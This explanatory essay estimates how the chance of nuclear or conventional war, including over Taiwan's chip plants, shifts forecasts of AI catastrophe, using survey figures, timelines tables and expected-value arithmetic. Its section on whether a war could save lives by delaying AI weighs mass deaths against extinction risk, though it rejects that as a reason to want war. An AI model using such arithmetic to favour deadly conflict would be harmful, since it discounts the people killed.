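If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and advanced AI is five years away, the chance of a war before then is about 5% (1 − 0.99^5). If a war would change the chance of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, the possibility of war changes the total risk from AI by about 0.25 percentage points. An estimate of 10% that ignored war would become 9.75% if a war made AI safer, or 10.25% if it made AI more dangerous.

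If advanced AI is two years away, the chance of war coming first is 2%, and the total moves by 0.1 points. If it is 20 years away, the chance is 18%, and the total moves by 0.9 points. The 0.9 points is probably too high, because many of those wars would happen at least ten years before advanced AI. The world would have time to recover, so the effect of those wars on AI should be less than five points.

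Five points is a large change by the standards of expert forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Going from rapid to slow progress in peacetime would therefore lower the risk by eight points at most, and a war would leave a more hostile world than a peacetime slowdown would.

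The risk also can't fall by more than the starting estimate, so someone who starts at 2% can't lower it by five points. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, and their median in September 2026 was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

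Forecasts of AI catastrophe and of nuclear war can be compared only if they define a catastrophe the same way. Experts surveyed by the University of Queensland (2026) thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years. But they counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, and almost any nuclear war would also meet that definition.

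The direction of the effect matters as much as its size. The earlier rough estimate was a 45% chance that losing Taiwan's plants in a limited war would make advanced AI safer. If the loss raises or lowers AI risk by five points, the average effect is a rise of half a point (0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5). The chance of making AI safer was put at 35% for a general US–Russia war and 25% for a general US–China war, so the same five-point effect gives average rises of 1.5 and 2.5 points.

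### How likely a nuclear war is

The largest survey of experts on this question, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median specialist gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

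A quarter of the specialists gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more, which is about 1% a year. The yearly rate in the worked example is therefore high, but many specialists would accept it.

A war's death toll is a poor guide to how many chip plants it would stop, so a threshold of ten million deaths is poorly suited to estimating the effect on AI. The specialists' median estimates of the chance before 2030 were 1% for a deliberate nuclear attack and 1.3% for one launched in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. Together these suggest roughly a 0.4% chance per year of nuclear use of any size.

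Earlier surveys used other definitions and gave both higher and lower rates. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this is only weak evidence that they were too pessimistic, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

Some of the news since the 2024 survey has been bad. The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, expired in February 2026. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) describes it as the last arms control agreement rooted in Cold War negotiations. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of the strategists surveyed expected another world war within ten years. Someone who thinks a war slightly more likely than not counts the same in that figure as someone who is certain of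 it, so it doesn't mean there is a 40% chance of war.

A conventional war over Taiwan is a more likely danger to AI than a nuclear war, because it is many times more likely to stop Taiwan's chip plants. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) puts the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030 at 1.3%, and the chance of a large military clash over Taiwan at 11%. The specialists in the 2024 survey gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes a 37% chance before 2030 from the forecasting site Manifold, which probably doesn't count blockades.

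Hu and colleagues probably understate the chance that such a war would turn nuclear. They estimate that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would raise the chance of a nuclear exchange only from 1.3% to 2%. In their model, a crisis affects that chance through American decisions to deploy nuclear weapons in the region. After a takeover, the chance of a deployment is 38%. The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with a deployment and 1.1% without one, for a weighted average of 2% (0.38 × 3.4 + 0.62 × 1.1). But American and Chinese forces could be fighting each other by then, which would raise the risk of an exchange with or without new deployments. The median specialist in the 2024 survey thought an invasion would multiply the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3.

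### When advanced AI might arrive

Recent forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than 20 years. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They had moved their forecasts earlier largely because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), surveyed that spring, expected a much longer wait. They gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and their median date if it did was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition, which required most of the panel to agree that AGI existed.

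The later dates deserve less weight than the number of experts behind them suggests. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most had been too slow, with superforecasters among the slowest. In the spring survey, for example, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. However, Todd tested only near-term predictions, and people who got those wrong could still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades.

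The table combines the survey rates with three possible dates for advanced AI and shows the chance that nuclear war comes first.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | AI 2 years away | AI 5 years away | AI 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (median superforecaster) | 0.1% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 0.25% (median specialist) | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 1% (worked example) | 2% | 4.9% | 18% |

A forecaster who is unsure when AI will arrive should average across these columns. With a 50% chance that AI is two years away, 30% for five years and 20% for 20 years, the 1% rate gives a 6% chance that war comes first. More than half of that 6% comes from the 20-year case, even though that case is only 20% likely. So even someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon can find that nuclear war matters to their forecast, mainly because AI might take longer than they expect.

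### AI progress as a cause of war

These calculations treat war and AI as independent, but rapid progress in AI could itself cause a war. Cotton-Barratt starts from a standard account of why states fight even when both would be better off with a settlement. One reason is that neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Today, a government that breaks its word can expect retaliation. If AI gave one country such a lead that nobody could retaliate, others would have little reason to trust its promises, and a rival might decide that its best chance was to fight before the lead grew that large.

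Faster research would also give governments more secrets about their own weapons, so they would be more likely to misjudge each other's strength. Leaders would have to make decisions about technology they had only just heard of.

Cotton-Barratt notes that even someone with no idea whether AI would make war more or less likely should be worried. Suppose AI is equally likely to multiply the yearly risk of war by ten or divide it by ten. The average risk is then about five times its present level, because a tenfold increase adds far more risk than a tenfold decrease removes.

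AI does not have to be very advanced to add to the danger of nuclear war. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that current systems could speed up escalation in a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information.

If the risk of war rises as AI approaches, short timelines give less protection than the table suggests. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% in an ordinary year but 3% in each of the last two years before advanced AI. The chance that war comes before advanced AI is then 5.9% if AI is two years away, 7.3% if it is five and 14% if it is 20. More of the wars would also happen just before advanced AI, when they would probably delay it least, and many would be fought over AI.

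Hostility between the United States and China also makes both war and careless AI development more likely. A world that has had a nuclear war would therefore probably have had dangerous AI even without the war, so comparing it with an average peaceful world would overstate the war's effect. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues caution that the changes in their respondents' forecasts do not measure the causal effect of an event such as an invasion.

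Work to prevent war and work to manage AI therefore overlap. Cotton-Barratt suggests that governments agree early about how to share the power AI brings, so that no country thinks war is its best option. He also proposes ensuring that leaders understand the strategic situation. One reader objected that attempts to change people's beliefs did little in other disasters. Cotton-Barratt replied that only a few decision-makers would need convincing. In the 2024 survey, the median specialist thought a secure network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. The same network could help them negotiate about AI in a crisis.

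### What the war itself would cost

Estimating the direct harm of a war doesn't require a long chain of assumptions. In the Rutgers scenario, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan immediately kills more than 100 million people, before any famine. Hu and colleagues cite projections that even a non-nuclear war over Taiwan could cost the world more than $10 trillion, about a tenth of its yearly economic output.

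Famine could kill more people than the explosions, including in countries that took no part in the war. A commission for the medical journal *The Lancet* included famine when it compared 17 threats to health up to 2100. The commission put nuclear war and the malicious use of AI at the top, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) adds that both are unlikely.

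The commission measured harm in years of healthy life lost, which leaves out much of the damage to institutions. A country could lose its courts, banks, universities and elected government. Some survivors would live for decades without them, ruled by whoever controlled the food and weapons.

### Whether a delay could outweigh the deaths

An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth many lives. If a war lowered the chance of human extinction by five percentage points, that reduction would save an expected 410 million of the 8.2 billion people alive today, four times the immediate deaths in the Rutgers scenario. The gap would be far larger if future generations also counted, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, whereas people would survive most nuclear wars and could rebuild.

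This argument works only if the war would make AI safer, and nobody knows that it would. If the war kills 100 million people and changes the risk from AI by five percentage points in either direction, the chance that it makes AI safer has to be above 62% for the war to save more lives than it takes, on average. The estimate of that chance for the loss of Taiwan's plants was 45%.

People who care mainly about future generations might accept anything above 50%, and the evidence is thin enough that someone could defend 60%. At 60%, the average reduction in AI risk is one point. But a nuclear war would also make other catastrophes more likely. In the earlier example, a four-year delay in a more dangerous postwar world had to lower AI risk by two points to break even.

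The wars that would kill the fewest people would also tend to cause the shortest delays. An India–Pakistan war would probably delay AI by less than six months. Even on the generous assumption that each year of delay lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, six months would save 41 million lives on average, less than half the number the war would kill immediately. A general war between the United States and China could delay AI by decades. But if it killed a billion people, it would have to lower the risk by 12 percentage points to offset those deaths. That is more than the median expert's estimate of the total risk by 2100, even with rapid progress.

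Governments and companies can also gain time without killing anyone. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in development, followed by an international agreement. A pause would leave safety researchers alive and their laboratories open, though it might never happen, or a country might cheat. Still, governments are already willing to intervene. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would block a model's first release on safety grounds. Blocking a release is a much smaller step than pausing development, but it uses some of the same powers.

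Many people would reject the comparison whatever the numbers, because they think it is wrong to kill some people to lower a risk to others. The calculation can help a funder judge how much preventing a war is worth, but it is not a reason to want one.

### Common errors

Estimates of this kind often use a single probability and a single effect for all nuclear wars. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) distinguishes 14 ways a nuclear war could begin, and the effects on AI vary just as much. In the 2024 survey, specialists typically thought that if a nuclear catastrophe happened, there was about a 15% chance that India and Pakistan would be the main cause. Applying the 2.5-point rise for a US–China war to an India–Pakistan war would greatly overstate the effect, because an India–Pakistan war would barely affect AI.

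Forecasters can also easily count the same lost fabs twice. If a conventional war over Taiwan stops the fabs and causes a four-year delay, and nuclear weapons then extend the delay to six years, preventing the nuclear stage would shorten the delay by two years. Some AI forecasts, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders', already include the risk of war, so subtracting a further amount for war counts it twice.

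A war that delayed advanced AI would also leave fewer people and chips for safety work, so each year of delay would add less than a year of safety work at the prewar pace.

Outdated AI timelines can distort the result more than any of these. At a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, the chance that war comes first is about 21% if advanced AI arrives in 2050, but 2% if it arrives at the end of 2028. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. At the same risk, that change cuts the chance of war coming first by more than a third.
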